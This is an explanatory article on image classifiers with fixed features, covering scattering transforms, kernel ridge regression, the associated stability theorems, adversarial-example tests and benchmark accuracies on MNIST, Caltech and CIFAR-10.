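# Image classifiers with fixed features: scattering transforms, random features and neural tangent kernels

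## What is fixed in these classifiers, and what is still learned?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters). A training algorithm tunes these parameters until the network labels a set of example images correctly. In a simpler design, a feature map first turns the image into a list of numbers, called features. A linear classifier then scores each class by a weighted sum of the features and picks the class with the highest score. The features are fixed if training sets only the weights of the sum and never changes the feature map's formula to reduce classification error.

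Three families of fixed-feature classifiers have been studied extensively. Scattering transforms filter the image with wavelets (short wave-shaped patterns, each sensitive to detail of one size and direction), take the size of the response, repeat these two steps, and average the results locally. The second family compares every part of the image with thousands of random filters or with patches (small squares cut from training images). The third uses similarity formulas derived from infinitely wide neural networks.

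Researchers study these classifiers partly because they are easier to analyze mathematically. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) describe deep networks as black boxes that are hard to analyze, and aim to build one that is simple enough to study mathematically but still matches more complex networks on large problems. A model made only of known operations is also a useful baseline, because the accuracy gap between it and a trained network is roughly what learning the features contributes.

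The other interest is accountability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use models that are interpretable by design instead of black boxes explained by a second model. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, she reasons, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a static dataset, while being able to read the model led to better data and then to better predictions.

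That evidence comes from tables whose columns have clear meanings, whereas a single pixel means very little. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, and claims only that some forms of interpretability can be added to vision models without loss of accuracy. For structured data she often looks for sparsity, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A classifier with hundreds of thousands of features has far too many for a person to hold in mind, even if its formula is exact.

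### Features, weights and similarities

A linear classifier computes WΦ(x) + b and returns the class with the largest entry. Here Φ(x) is the list of features of an image x, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b is a list of offsets, one per class. Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) note in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* that a linear feature map cannot help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums of pixels is still a weighted sum of pixels. The benefit has to come from nonlinear steps, such as taking an absolute value or setting negative numbers to zero. They also prove that if some linear operation recovers the pixels from the features, the best linear classifier on the features makes no more errors than the best one on the pixels. This guarantee applies to the best possible weights, and training still has to find good ones from a limited number of images.

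A linear classifier has two equivalent forms, as a toy example shows. Suppose a feature map returns two numbers, the strength of straight edges and the amount of green. The training set holds one truck with features (2, 1) and target +1, and one frog with features (1, 2) and target −1. With weights (½, −½), the truck scores ½ and the frog −½, so the sign of the score separates them. A new image with features (3, 1) scores ½·3 − ½·1 = 1, so the classifier labels it "truck".

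The weights (½, −½) equal half the truck's features minus half the frog's. We can measure the similarity of two images by the inner product of their features, multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The new image has similarity 2·3 + 1·1 = 7 to the truck and 1·3 + 2·1 = 5 to the frog, and half of 7 minus half of 5 is again 1. Weighting similarities to the training images therefore gives the same classifier as weighting features. The function that computes the similarity is called the kernel, K(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′).

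Kernel ridge regression is a standard way to find the coefficients. It starts from the weights w that minimise the squared errors on the n training images plus a penalty on large weights:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·Φ(xᵢ))² + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is the target for training image xᵢ, and λ is a positive number that the user picks. Any part of w at right angles to all the training features leaves the training scores alone and only adds to the penalty. The best w therefore has no such part, which makes it a weighted sum of the training features. Substituting that sum leaves a problem about similarities only, and its solution is

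f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x), with α = (**K** + λI)⁻¹y

where **K** is the n-by-n table of similarities between training images, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of targets. For the truck and the frog the table has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and λ = 1 gives α = (½, −½), as in the example. With more than two classes, each class gets its own list of targets and its own f, and the highest f wins. Many pipelines fit the weights by logistic regression instead, which penalises a low probability for the correct class. It has no closed formula, so the computer approaches the best weights step by step.

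The choice between weights and similarities depends mostly on how much storage and computation each needs. Weights require one number per feature and class, while similarities require an n-by-n table, which has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 training images. The table is worth using when there are very many features, because a kernel can have a short formula even if its feature list is long. For example, if images have just two pixels, p and q, the square of the ordinary inner product of two images is a kernel with features p², √2·pq and q², but it can be computed without writing those features out. An infinitely wide network has an infinite feature list, and a computer can still evaluate its kernel.

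### Three degrees of fixedness

"Fixed" covers two situations. Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, call a kernel data-driven if its feature map depends on the training images and data-independent otherwise.

Data-independent features, such as wavelets with a written formula or filters filled with random noise, can be computed without the training set. Data-driven features use the training images but ignore their labels. For instance, Thiry and colleagues draw patches of 6 by 6 pixels at random from the training images and whiten them, which means transforming them linearly to remove the correlations between pixels. Whitening uses the average patch and the covariances between its pixels, both computed from the training images. In the comparisons that Thiry and colleagues gathered, using statistics or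 patches from the training images added between 5 and 8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

With learned features, training changes the feature map itself, usually by gradient descent, which moves all the parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers the error on the labelled images. A classifier no longer counts as having fixed features if training changes even a small part of its feature map. For example, the network of Zarka, Thiry and colleagues has partly learned features because it begins with a scattering transform whose wavelets never change, but then passes the result through one matrix that training fits to the labels together with the classifier.

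Some cases are borderline. Most pipelines standardise each feature, shifting and rescaling it to a common range with numbers taken from the training set. This uses the data, but Thiry and colleagues treat it as an aid to optimisation and do not count it. Frozen networks are easier to mistake for fixed features. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network of seven billion parameters that is trained on unlabelled images and then kept unchanged while a linear classifier is added on top. The classifier uses the network as a fixed feature map, but the network's parameters come from a very long optimisation rather than a formula written down in advance, so DINOv3 belongs with learned features.

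Even the strictest pipeline learns its final classifier from labelled images, and that classifier can be large. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so a linear classifier that sorts the pixels directly into ten classes has 30,730 parameters. With 100,000 features and 1,000 classes, it has about 100 million. Thiry and colleagues save memory by splitting their classifier into two linear steps with only 128 channels between them. The combined classifier is still linear, and training it takes 175 passes through CIFAR-10.

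People also choose the hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't change. Zarka, Guth and Mallat use wavelets in eight directions and at most two rounds of wavelet filtering, with three scales for CIFAR-10 and four for the much larger ImageNet. Thiry and colleagues set the width and number of the patches, the strength of the whitening, and the share of patches (40%) that counts as close to a given spot in the image. Researchers commonly choose these values by trying several and comparing accuracy. Because accuracy depends on the labels, some information about the labels reaches the feature map, but through a few human decisions rather than millions of learned parameters. The choice of wavelets also draws on knowledge about images that didn't come from a training set.

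### The benchmarks and the two ends of the scale

Almost all results for these classifiers are on two collections of photographs. One of them, CIFAR-10, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, according to *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (2025). Random guessing is therefore right 10% of the time.

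The usual 2012 version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog. Papers usually report accuracy on the validation images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is the classifier's first guess, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose true class is among its first five. Random guessing gives 0.1% and 0.5%. Older papers often report only top-5 accuracy, which is much easier to score well on, so a top-5 figure from one paper is hard to compare with a top-1 figure from another.

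The simplest case is a linear classifier with no feature map. Zarka, Guth and Mallat trained one on raw CIFAR-10 pixels and measured an error of 60.5%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same kind of classifier has an error of only 7.4%. They attribute the difference to the position of the objects. MNIST digits are centred, so the average "3" still looks like a 3, whereas CIFAR-10 objects can be anywhere in the image, so the average image of a class is close to a uniform patch of colour. A weighted sum of pixels therefore captures little beyond average colour, and a useful feature map has to provide features that persist when the object moves.

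The best trained networks classify nearly all CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A small convolutional network (one whose filters slide across the image) with about 550,000 parameters gets 86% right in *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?*. A recipe in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reaches 96% after about 25 seconds of training. The best variant in *Residual Feature-Reutilization Inception Network for Image Classification* (2024) reaches 98.35% without extra training data. A linear classifier on the frozen features of DINOv3 reaches 99.6%, but DINOv3 was first trained on vastly more images. The fairer comparison for a fixed-feature classifier that uses only the 50,000 training images is therefore 98%.

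Accuracy took longer to rise on ImageNet. *DINOv3* lists top-1 accuracies of 59.3% for AlexNet, which started the present era in 2012, and 78.6% for the residual networks of 2015. Linear classifiers on frozen, learned features now reach 88.4% with DINOv3 and 89.3% with a model from *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained on billions of images and videos from Facebook and Instagram. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) names EVA-02 as the best performer on ImageNet, and *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) notes that it passes 90% with 304 million parameters.

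Label errors make accuracies this high hard to interpret. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, rechecked the whole ImageNet validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. After removing those images and merging classes with the same meaning, they measured 91.3% accuracy for EVA-02 on the original labels. Their numbers imply that EVA-02 predicts the original label for roughly a third or more of the images where the new annotators reject it, which is hard to explain unless the network has also learned the dataset's labelling patterns. A gap of a point or two between the leading networks therefore means little, but the gaps between learned and fixed features on ImageNet are many times larger, and label errors cannot account for them.

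## How does a scattering transform compute features, and what is proved about them?

A linear classifier on raw pixels does badly on photographs largely because objects can appear anywhere in the frame. The scattering transform is a feature map designed to handle this variation in position. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) defined it and proved its main properties, and *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) used it to classify handwritten digits and textures.

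Simpler ways of ignoring position have serious drawbacks. Blurring an image makes it nearly insensitive to small shifts, but it also removes edges and texture. The Fourier modulus represents the image as a sum of waves that each fill the whole frame, and keeps only the strength of each wave. Shifting the image moves the waves' crests but doesn't change their strengths, so these features stay the same. They do change when the image is stretched. Enlarging an image by 1% turns a wave of 10 cycles into one of 9.9, which hardly matters, but it turns a wave of 100 cycles into one of 99, and its strength then lands in a different entry of the feature list. Mallat shows that this error grows in proportion to the frequency, without limit.

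Wavelets avoid the problem because each one responds to a band of frequencies, and the bands are wider at higher frequencies. A band around 100 cycles might run from 70 to 140, so a wave that shifts from 100 to 99 cycles stays well inside it.

### The computation, step by step

The usual choice is the Morlet wavelet, a ripple under a bell-shaped window:

ψ(u) = C₁ (e^{iu·ξ} − C₂) e^{−|u|²/(2σ²)}

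Here u is a position in the image, ξ sets the direction and frequency of the ripple, σ sets the width of the window, and the constant C₂ makes the values of the wavelet sum to zero. The wavelet is complex, so it is equivalent to two real filters in the same place, a cosine ripple and a sine ripple a quarter of a cycle apart. Stretching this wavelet by factors of 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^(J−1) and rotating each version to L angles gives JL filters. Typically, J is between 2 and 4 and L = 8.

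Convolving an image x with a filter, written x ⋆ ψ, means sliding the filter over the image and computing a weighted sum of the pixels at every position. The transform then has four steps:

1. Blur the image with a bell-shaped window φ about 2^J pixels wide, and keep one value every 2^J pixels. These are the zeroth-order coefficients, x ⋆ φ.
2. Convolve the original image with each wavelet and take the modulus, √(a² + b²) for a complex number a + bi, at every position. This gives JL maps |x ⋆ ψ₁|.
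3. Blur and subsample each map as in step 1. These are the first-order coefficients, |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ.
4. Go back to the maps of step 2 before blurring, convolve each with every coarser wavelet, take the modulus again, then blur and subsample. These are the second-order coefficients, ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ.

The feature list Φ(x) is all of these coefficients together.

The modulus is needed because a wavelet's values sum to zero, so averaging its response directly gives zero. Mallat notes that any linear transformation of the response that is unaffected by shifts must also be zero, so the operation applied before averaging has to be nonlinear. Bruna and Mallat require this operation to give the same result whether it comes before or after a deformation of the image, which forces it to act on each position separately. They also require it to preserve the overall size of the signal and never increase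 the distance between two signals. Only the modulus meets these requirements, up to a constant factor of size one.

The wavelets are complex so that the modulus follows the smooth outline of a ripple. As the ripple passes under the filter, the cosine part of the response falls while the sine part rises, which keeps the modulus smooth. The modulus of a real wavelet's response would have a sharp kink at every zero crossing, and those kinks would restore the fine detail that this step is meant to smooth out.

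A first-order coefficient measures how much detail of a given size and direction there is near a given place. It closely resembles SIFT, a hand-designed descriptor common before 2012 that sorts local brightness changes into eight directions. The final blur discards how the detail is arranged inside the window, and second-order coefficients recover part of this information. Mallat illustrates this with two waves of similar frequency that fall into the same wavelet's band. Their combined strength rises and falls at a frequency equal to the difference between theirs. The first-order coefficient keeps only the average strength, while a second-order coefficient detects this variation using a coarser wavelet tuned to that frequency.

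### A worked example on eight samples

A signal of eight samples on a ring, where sample 7 is next to sample 0, is enough to show this. Signal A has spikes of height 4 at positions 0 and 4. Signal B has them at positions 0 and 2. The fine filter, (1, −1)/2, takes half the difference between each sample and the one before it. The coarse filter adds a sample and the three before it, subtracts the other four, and divides by 8. Each filter's coefficients sum to zero, as a wavelet's do. The filters are real instead of complex to keep the arithmetic short. The average is over the whole ring.

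| Step | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 4, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean (order 0) | 1 | 1 |
| After fine filter | 2, −2, 0, 0, 2, −2, 0, 0 | 2, −2, 2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean without modulus | 0 | 0 |
| Modulus | 2, 2, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean modulus (order 1) | 1 | 1 |
| After coarse filter | 0 everywhere | −½, 0, ½, 1, ½, 0, −½, −1 |
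| Mean modulus (order 2) | 0 | ½ |

The two signals have the same averages at orders 0 and 1 because they have the same number of spikes with the same edges, but the spikes are spaced differently. In A, any four neighbouring moduli add up to 4, so the coarse filter's output is zero everywhere. In B, the larger moduli are concentrated in one half of the ring, so the output is not zero everywhere. Rotating either signal around the ring rotates every row in the table and leaves all the means unchanged.

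Bruna and Mallat show the same effect with two real pictures, one of smooth regions and one of a uniform texture. The pictures have equal first-order coefficients, but the smooth one has larger second-order coefficients because its wavelet responses are concentrated in a few places.

### How many features there are, and how much of the image they keep

At each position there is one zeroth-order coefficient and one first-order coefficient for each of the JL wavelets. A second-order coefficient needs a pair of scales, the second coarser than the first. There are J(J−1)/2 such pairs and L² combinations of angles for each. The number of channels per colour is therefore

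1 + JL + L²J(J−1)/2

The other pairs of scales give coefficients close to zero. The modulus replaces the first wavelet's oscillating response with its slowly varying envelope, so a second wavelet at the same or a finer scale barely responds to it.

*Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues, 2018) uses L = 8 and J = 2 for CIFAR-10. This gives 1 + 16 + 64 = 81 channels per colour, or 243 for the three colours. Each channel has one value every 4 pixels, so a 32-by-32 image has 8 × 8 positions and 15,552 features. For ImageNet images cropped to 224 pixels, J = 4 gives 1 + 32 + 384 = 417 channels per colour on a grid of 14 × 14 positions, or 245,196 features across the three colours.

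| J | Window (pixels) | Channels per colour | Features, 32-pixel image | Features, 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 81 | 15,552 | 762,048 |
| 3 | 8 | 217 | 10,416 | 510,384 |
| 4 | 16 | 417 | 5,004 | 245,196 |
| 5 | 32 | 681 | 2,043 | 100,107 |

The images themselves have 3,072 and 150,528 pixel values, so at the usual settings the transform expands the image.

Most of these features have little energy, which is the sum of the squared coefficients. Bruna and Mallat measured how energy divides among the orders on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. With J = 2, the zeroth order holds 87.6% of the energy, the first order 12.0% and the second only 0.35%, although the second order supplies most of the channels. With J = 4, the shares are 61.5%, 33.9% and 4.1%, because the wider window blurs away more detail and the higher orders capture what is lost. The third order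 stays below 1% up to J = 5 and reaches 3.6% at J = 7, so most programs stop at order two. But energy is a poor measure of usefulness. In experiments by Oyallon and Mallat, adding the second order raised accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101 by several points.

To see what the coefficients retain, Oyallon and colleagues tried to rebuild a 256-by-256 colour image from them. They started from faint random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until its scattering coefficients matched those of the original. For J = 2, 3 and 4 the result was a good copy. At J = 5 and 6 the coefficients still matched almost exactly, but the rebuilt image had visibly lost corners and borders. From J = 7 only some textures remained, and the colours no longer lined up.

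The number of coefficients may explain this. The image has 196,608 pixel values. The transform produces 320,256 coefficients at J = 4 but only 130,752 at J = 5, which is too few to determine every pixel value. Very different images can then have nearly the same features, and no classifier using those features could separate them. Oyallon and colleagues therefore keep J below 5.

### The theorems

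Mallat's results apply to images treated as functions on an infinite plane, not as finite grids of pixels. In the formulas below, ‖x‖ is the norm of a signal or feature list x, the square root of its energy.

The simplest result is that the transform is non-expansive:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

The distance between the scattering features of two images x and y is never larger than the distance between their pixels. The proof assumes that at every frequency the squared strengths of the blur and all the wavelets add up to at most 1. For the Morlet wavelets that Bruna and Mallat use, this sum lies between 0.75 and 1. Under this condition, filtering cannot increase the length of any signal, including the difference x − y. The modulus cannot increase a difference either, because | |a| − |b| | ≤ |a − b| for any two complex numbers. One round of filtering and modulus therefore never increases the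 distance between two images, and neither do repeated rounds.

With exact filters and infinitely many orders, the transform also preserves energy, ‖Φ(x)‖ = ‖x‖, provided the wavelet meets a technical condition. Mallat checks this condition for one wavelet in one dimension. Arias, Barbieri and Hernández (2025), in *Scattering Networks on Noncommutative Finite Groups*, remark that nobody has reported a wavelet that meets it in two or more dimensions, as images require. According to *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* (2026), later work proved energy preservation under much weaker conditions, and also proved that the energy left for deeper layers can shrink arbitrarily slowly. Stopping at order two is therefore justified by measurements on photographs, but no theorem justifies it for every image.

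Scattering features are approximately invariant to translation. Shifting the image by a distance |c| changes them in proportion to |c|/2^J, so the change vanishes as the window grows. There is no sharp cutoff at 2^J, although people often describe the features as "invariant up to 2^J". With a 16-pixel window, a 1-pixel shift changes the features little, but an 8-pixel shift changes them considerably. Keeping only one value per window makes the features slightly less invariant in practice, and Oyallon and colleagues compensate by cropping their training images at random positions.

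The result that motivated the whole construction is about deformations. Let τ(u) be a displacement that varies over the image, so that the deformed image is x_τ(u) = x(u − τ(u)). If τ is smooth and its gradient is at most ½, then for a transform with m orders (counting order zero)

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · ( |τ|/2^J + J·|∇τ| + |Hτ| )

where each quantity in the brackets is the largest value it takes anywhere in the image. Mallat gives the factor J in a slightly finer logarithmic form. The three terms are:

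- |τ|/2^J is the furthest that any point moves, measured in windows. A plain shift has only this term.
- |∇τ| is the amount of local stretching, shearing or rotation. It is 0.02 for a 2% enlargement.
- |Hτ| measures how abruptly the stretching changes from place to place. It is zero for a uniform enlargement and small for a gentle warp.

Enlarging a 224-pixel image by 2% about its centre moves the corners about 3 pixels. With J = 4, the displacement term is about 0.2, the stretching term is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, and the last term is zero. The theorem does not give the constant C, so these values show how the change scales but not how large it is.

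Most importantly, the scattering bound does not depend on the image's frequency content, so it is the same for smooth and finely textured images. *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* points out that every non-expansive feature map, even the raw pixels, has a weaker guarantee, in which the features change by at most about |τ| times the size of the image's gradient. That guarantee is adequate for a smooth image but useless for a finely textured one, because the gradient is very large.

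This stability comes from the wavelets. Curvelets and shearlets are related filters that represent edges more efficiently by dividing the frequencies into thinner channels than wavelets do. The same paper proves that with such thin channels, an arbitrarily small smooth deformation can push fine detail from one channel into the next, which changes the features a great deal even in the first layer. The features are then stable only for smoother images. The paper also cites a proof that rough deformations can make even wavelet scattering unstable.

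Mallat also proves that when the displacement τ is small compared with the window, the features change approximately in proportion to τ, along directions given by their spatial gradient. This explains the choice of a linear classifier, because one whose weights are orthogonal to those directions is nearly unaffected by the displacement. The directions differ from image to image, so whether one set of weights can be orthogonal to enough of them depends on the data.

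### What lies outside the theorems

These guarantees all limit how much the features change when a picture is shifted, warped or slightly altered, but much of the variation within a class is of other kinds.

A displacement can only move parts of the picture that are already there. It cannot replace the lawn behind a dog with a sofa, or put a fence in front of the dog. The background contributes to every coefficient whose window it touches, so the features change when the background does. When a dog turns its head, one side of its face disappears and another comes into view, and no smooth displacement can produce the pixels that were hidden. Chairs with three legs, four legs or a single column have different structures, and no smooth displacement can turn one into another.

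Oyallon and colleagues write that the sources of variation in handwritten digits are completely known and that scattering handles them. More complex image collections also have non-geometric variation within each class, which is only partly understood. Scattering covers geometric changes only when they are small. *Bayesian Scattering* (Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a chain of small deformations can change what an image shows. Full invariance to deformation would be harmful because a handwritten 1 can be bent into a 7.

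None of these theorems proves that the transform separates classes. Non-expansiveness and the deformation bound are upper limits on distance, and a feature map that sent every image to zero would satisfy both. Energy preservation rules out that map, but it fixes only the norm of each feature vector, not the distance between two of them. The rebuilt images at J = 5 show that different pictures can have nearly equal coefficients. For classification, the distance between a cat and a dog should be large compared with the distance between two cats. No theorem about the filters alone can establish this, because it depends on what cats and dogs look like.

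### Rotations and other symmetries

Building more known symmetries into the transform can help it cover more variation. In the standard version, step 4 filters the map for each angle separately. At a corner, where a horizontal and a vertical edge meet, two of these maps respond strongly at the same point. Filtering and blurring the maps separately removes the information that the two responses coincided.

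*Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (Oyallon and Mallat, 2014) fixes this by treating the angle as a third coordinate, alongside the two for position. If the image turns, the first-order maps turn with it, and each response also moves to the map of a neighbouring angle. A rotation therefore shifts the responses around a ring of L angles, like the ring of eight samples above. The second-round wavelets extend over both position and angle, so they measure how responses vary from one direction to the next. This doubles the number of second-order channels, giving a total of 1 + JL + L²J(J−1) channels per colour, or 145 for J = 2.

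Fichera and colleagues do not average over the angles, so that the classifier can still use orientation where it matters. A 6, for example, looks like a 9 when it is upside down. For tasks where orientation is arbitrary, such as predicting the properties of molecules, they average the coefficients over all rotations, which also reduces the number of coefficients.

Arias and colleagues extend scattering to signals on any finite group, meaning a finite collection of transformations that can be combined and undone. This includes groups in which the order of operations matters, such as the reorderings of a list. They prove that the transform is non-expansive and preserves energy, under a condition much easier to meet than Mallat's. They also prove that transforming the signal transforms the coefficients in the same way. Deeper coefficients become less sensitive to the group's transformations,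 although this is partly because they become small. Their stability inequality is non-expansiveness, so it is not a counterpart of the deformation bound. In one of their examples, they tell barks from meows by representing the sounds on a group of shifts and scalings.

Oyallon and Mallat write that computing a scattering transform for a given symmetry group is not hard, but that it is hard to identify which groups matter for classifying photographs. Their transform treats the three colour channels separately and does not filter across scales. They suggest that networks learn the important transformations during training.

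### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Trained networks are known to be vulnerable to such changes. Oyallon and Mallat claimed that scattering avoids the instabilities seen in AlexNet because its operations are non-expansive and stable to deformations.

Four years later Oyallon and colleagues tested the claim on ImageNet, using a linear classifier on scattering features. For each pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would favour a chosen wrong class. They then shifted every value in that direction by the same amount, using the smallest amount that changed the classifier's answer. In their example, a correctly labelled tiger cat becomes a "magnetic compass", and the change to the picture is visible only when magnified. They conclude that non-expansive features are not enough to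 make a linear classifier robust.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. The deformation bound is irrelevant here, because the attack adds a pattern to the image and doesn't move its parts. Non-expansiveness does apply, and it limits how far the features can move. It puts no limit on the classifier's weights. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the correct class and a wrong one, a change δ in the image can alter the gap between their scores by as much as

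‖w₁ − w₂‖ · ‖δ‖

Suppose the correct class leads by 1 and ‖w₁ − w₂‖ = 2. The prediction is then guaranteed to stay the same only if ‖δ‖ is below ½. A 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each of them by ε gives ‖δ‖ = ε√150,528 ≈ 388ε. The guarantee therefore holds only for ε below about 0.0013 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is about a third of one step on the usual 255-step scale. Tiny changes to every pixel can add up to a large ‖δ‖, and the attack chooses them so that they all push the prediction in the same direction.

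Standardising the features, as many pipelines do, weakens the guarantee further. With J = 2, a typical second-order channel is roughly ten times weaker than a first-order one. Rescaling both to the same range multiplies the weaker channel by a large factor, so the map from pixels to rescaled features can increase the distance between two images.

A single printed example does not show how common such failures are, and the classifier initially gave "tiger cat" a probability of only 0.35. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect of attacks systematically on CIFAR-10. They put a small trained convolutional network on top of a scattering transform and let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 0.04%. The stable scattering features did not prevent this drop, although part of the weakness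 may come from the trained network, since the classifier in this test is not linear.

Adding random noise to the scattering features helped somewhat. With a moderate amount, accuracy was 56.3% on clean images and 20.7% under the same attack. An ordinary network trained on adversarial examples did better, with 58.1% and 31.5%. Su and Kempe also report 39.8% for the noisy version under AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that is normally harder to withstand. The 20.7% is the relevant figure because robustness means surviving the worst attack. The 39.8% is probably higher because it is difficult to aim an attack at a classifier whose output keeps changing.

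## How accurate is a simple classifier on scattering features?

On ordinary test images, simple classifiers on scattering features correctly classify more than 99% of handwritten digits but only about a quarter of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the features, and some of the best-known results come from classifiers that are not linear in the scattering features.

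Besides logistic regression, most of the experiments use a support vector machine (SVM). A linear SVM is a linear classifier whose weights leave the widest possible margin between the classes. A Gaussian SVM applies the same method to similarities of the form

K(x, x′) = exp(−‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² / 2σ²)

where Φ(x) is the list of scattering features and σ is a width that the user sets. This classifier can separate groups of images that no weighted sum of the scattering features can separate. The features still count as fixed, because the Gaussian kernel amounts to a second, longer feature map with a written formula.

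### Digits and textures

Bruna and Mallat tested scattering features on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They computed scattering coefficients up to order two, with six wavelet directions and windows of 8 pixels. They then applied a cosine transform across scales and angles, kept the lower-frequency half of the result, and rescaled each coefficient to run from −1 to 1. A Gaussian SVM has an error of 0.43% on these features and 1.4% on raw pixels. A convolutional network trained on the same images has an error of 0.53%. The difference between 0.43% and 0.53% is ten test images, too few to rank the two methods. Zarka, Guth and Mallat used logistic regression instead, and measured an error of 0.8% on scattering features and 7.4% on pixels.

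Bruna and Mallat also designed a classifier that uses the theory directly. For each class, it computes the average feature list and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the d directions in which the features vary most. It then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average, ignoring differences along that class's d directions. Ignoring those differences removes the effect of small deformations if they move the features along a few straight directions.

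The PCA classifier has an error rate of 0.7% on MNIST. With 40,000 training images, it models each class with 140 directions. The model of the correct class leaves out only 2% of the energy of a digit's features, while the best-fitting model of a wrong class leaves out four times as much. On MNIST digits rotated by random angles, the PCA classifier has an error rate of 4.4%, half that of a convolutional network. On USPS, a smaller collection of postal digits, scattering has error rates between 2.3% and 2.7%, depending on the classifier and the rescaling, compared with 2.4% for the best earlier method.

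The group version of scattering by Arias and colleagues reaches 97.1% on MNIST with an SVM, which is lower than Bruna and Mallat's scattering result. But the two experiments differ in more than the features, since an SVM on raw images scores only 92.0% in Arias and colleagues' experiment and 98.6% in Bruna and Mallat's.

Bruna and Mallat tested texture classification on CUReT, a collection of photographs of 61 materials under varied lighting and viewing angles. With 46 training images per material, the PCA classifier has an error of 0.2% on scattering features, 1% on the Fourier power spectrum and 17% on pixels. Two earlier methods built for textures have errors of about 1.5% and 2.4%.

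### Caltech-101 and Caltech-256

Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 contain photographs of objects in 101 and 256 classes. Oyallon and colleagues measured 62.8% accuracy for plain scattering on Caltech-101, with a linear SVM and 30 training images per class. Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre (2014), in *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering*, reached 68.8% by also filtering across angles. They resized the images to 128 by 128 pixels, used windows of 32 pixels and standardised every coefficient. They reached 34.6% on Caltech-256, with 60 training images per class and no colour.

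The paper compares these results with those of a seven-layer network trained on ImageNet. A linear SVM on the network's last layer gets 85.5% on Caltech-101 and 72.6% on Caltech-256, while one on its second layer gets 66.2% and 39.6%. Scattering is therefore roughly as useful as the network's first two layers, even though the network learned from ImageNet's labels. The network's advantage comes from its deeper layers.

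Oyallon and Mallat later raised the accuracy of scattering features to 79.9% on Caltech-101 and 43.6% on Caltech-256, with 30 training images per class. They used larger images and a Gaussian SVM, and they used the labels to select features. They also warn that Caltech-101 has a bias across its classes that classifiers typically exploit, while Caltech-256 does not have this bias.

### Why the figures for CIFAR-10 differ

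Two reported accuracies for scattering on CIFAR-10 differ by ten points. Zarka, Guth and Mallat's logistic regression reaches 72.3% (27.7% error), while Oyallon and Mallat report 82.3%. Both pipelines use 8-pixel windows and eight wavelet directions, so they start from nearly the same 10,416 features before any additions.

Oyallon and Mallat first convert the colours to one brightness channel and two colour-difference channels. After the scattering transform they take the logarithm of every coefficient. A change in lighting that multiplies the coefficients then only adds a constant, which the classifier can cancel. The final classifier is a Gaussian SVM. They measured the accuracy of five versions:

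| Features | Caltech-101 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to order 1 | 59.8% | 72.6% |
| Up to order 2 | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| Up to order 2, with selection | 75.4% | 81.6% |
| Up to order 2, filtered across angles | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| Up to order 2, filtered across angles, with selection | 79.9% | 82.3% |

The selection step uses the labels. For each class, it picks the feature that best predicts whether a training image belongs to that class, subtracts from the other features whatever the chosen one already accounts for, and repeats. On CIFAR-10 this leaves 2,000 of 19,632 features. Selection raises accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10 and by more than five on Caltech-101, where training images are scarce and using fewer features reduces overfitting. Filtering across angles adds 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 without selection and 0.7 with it.

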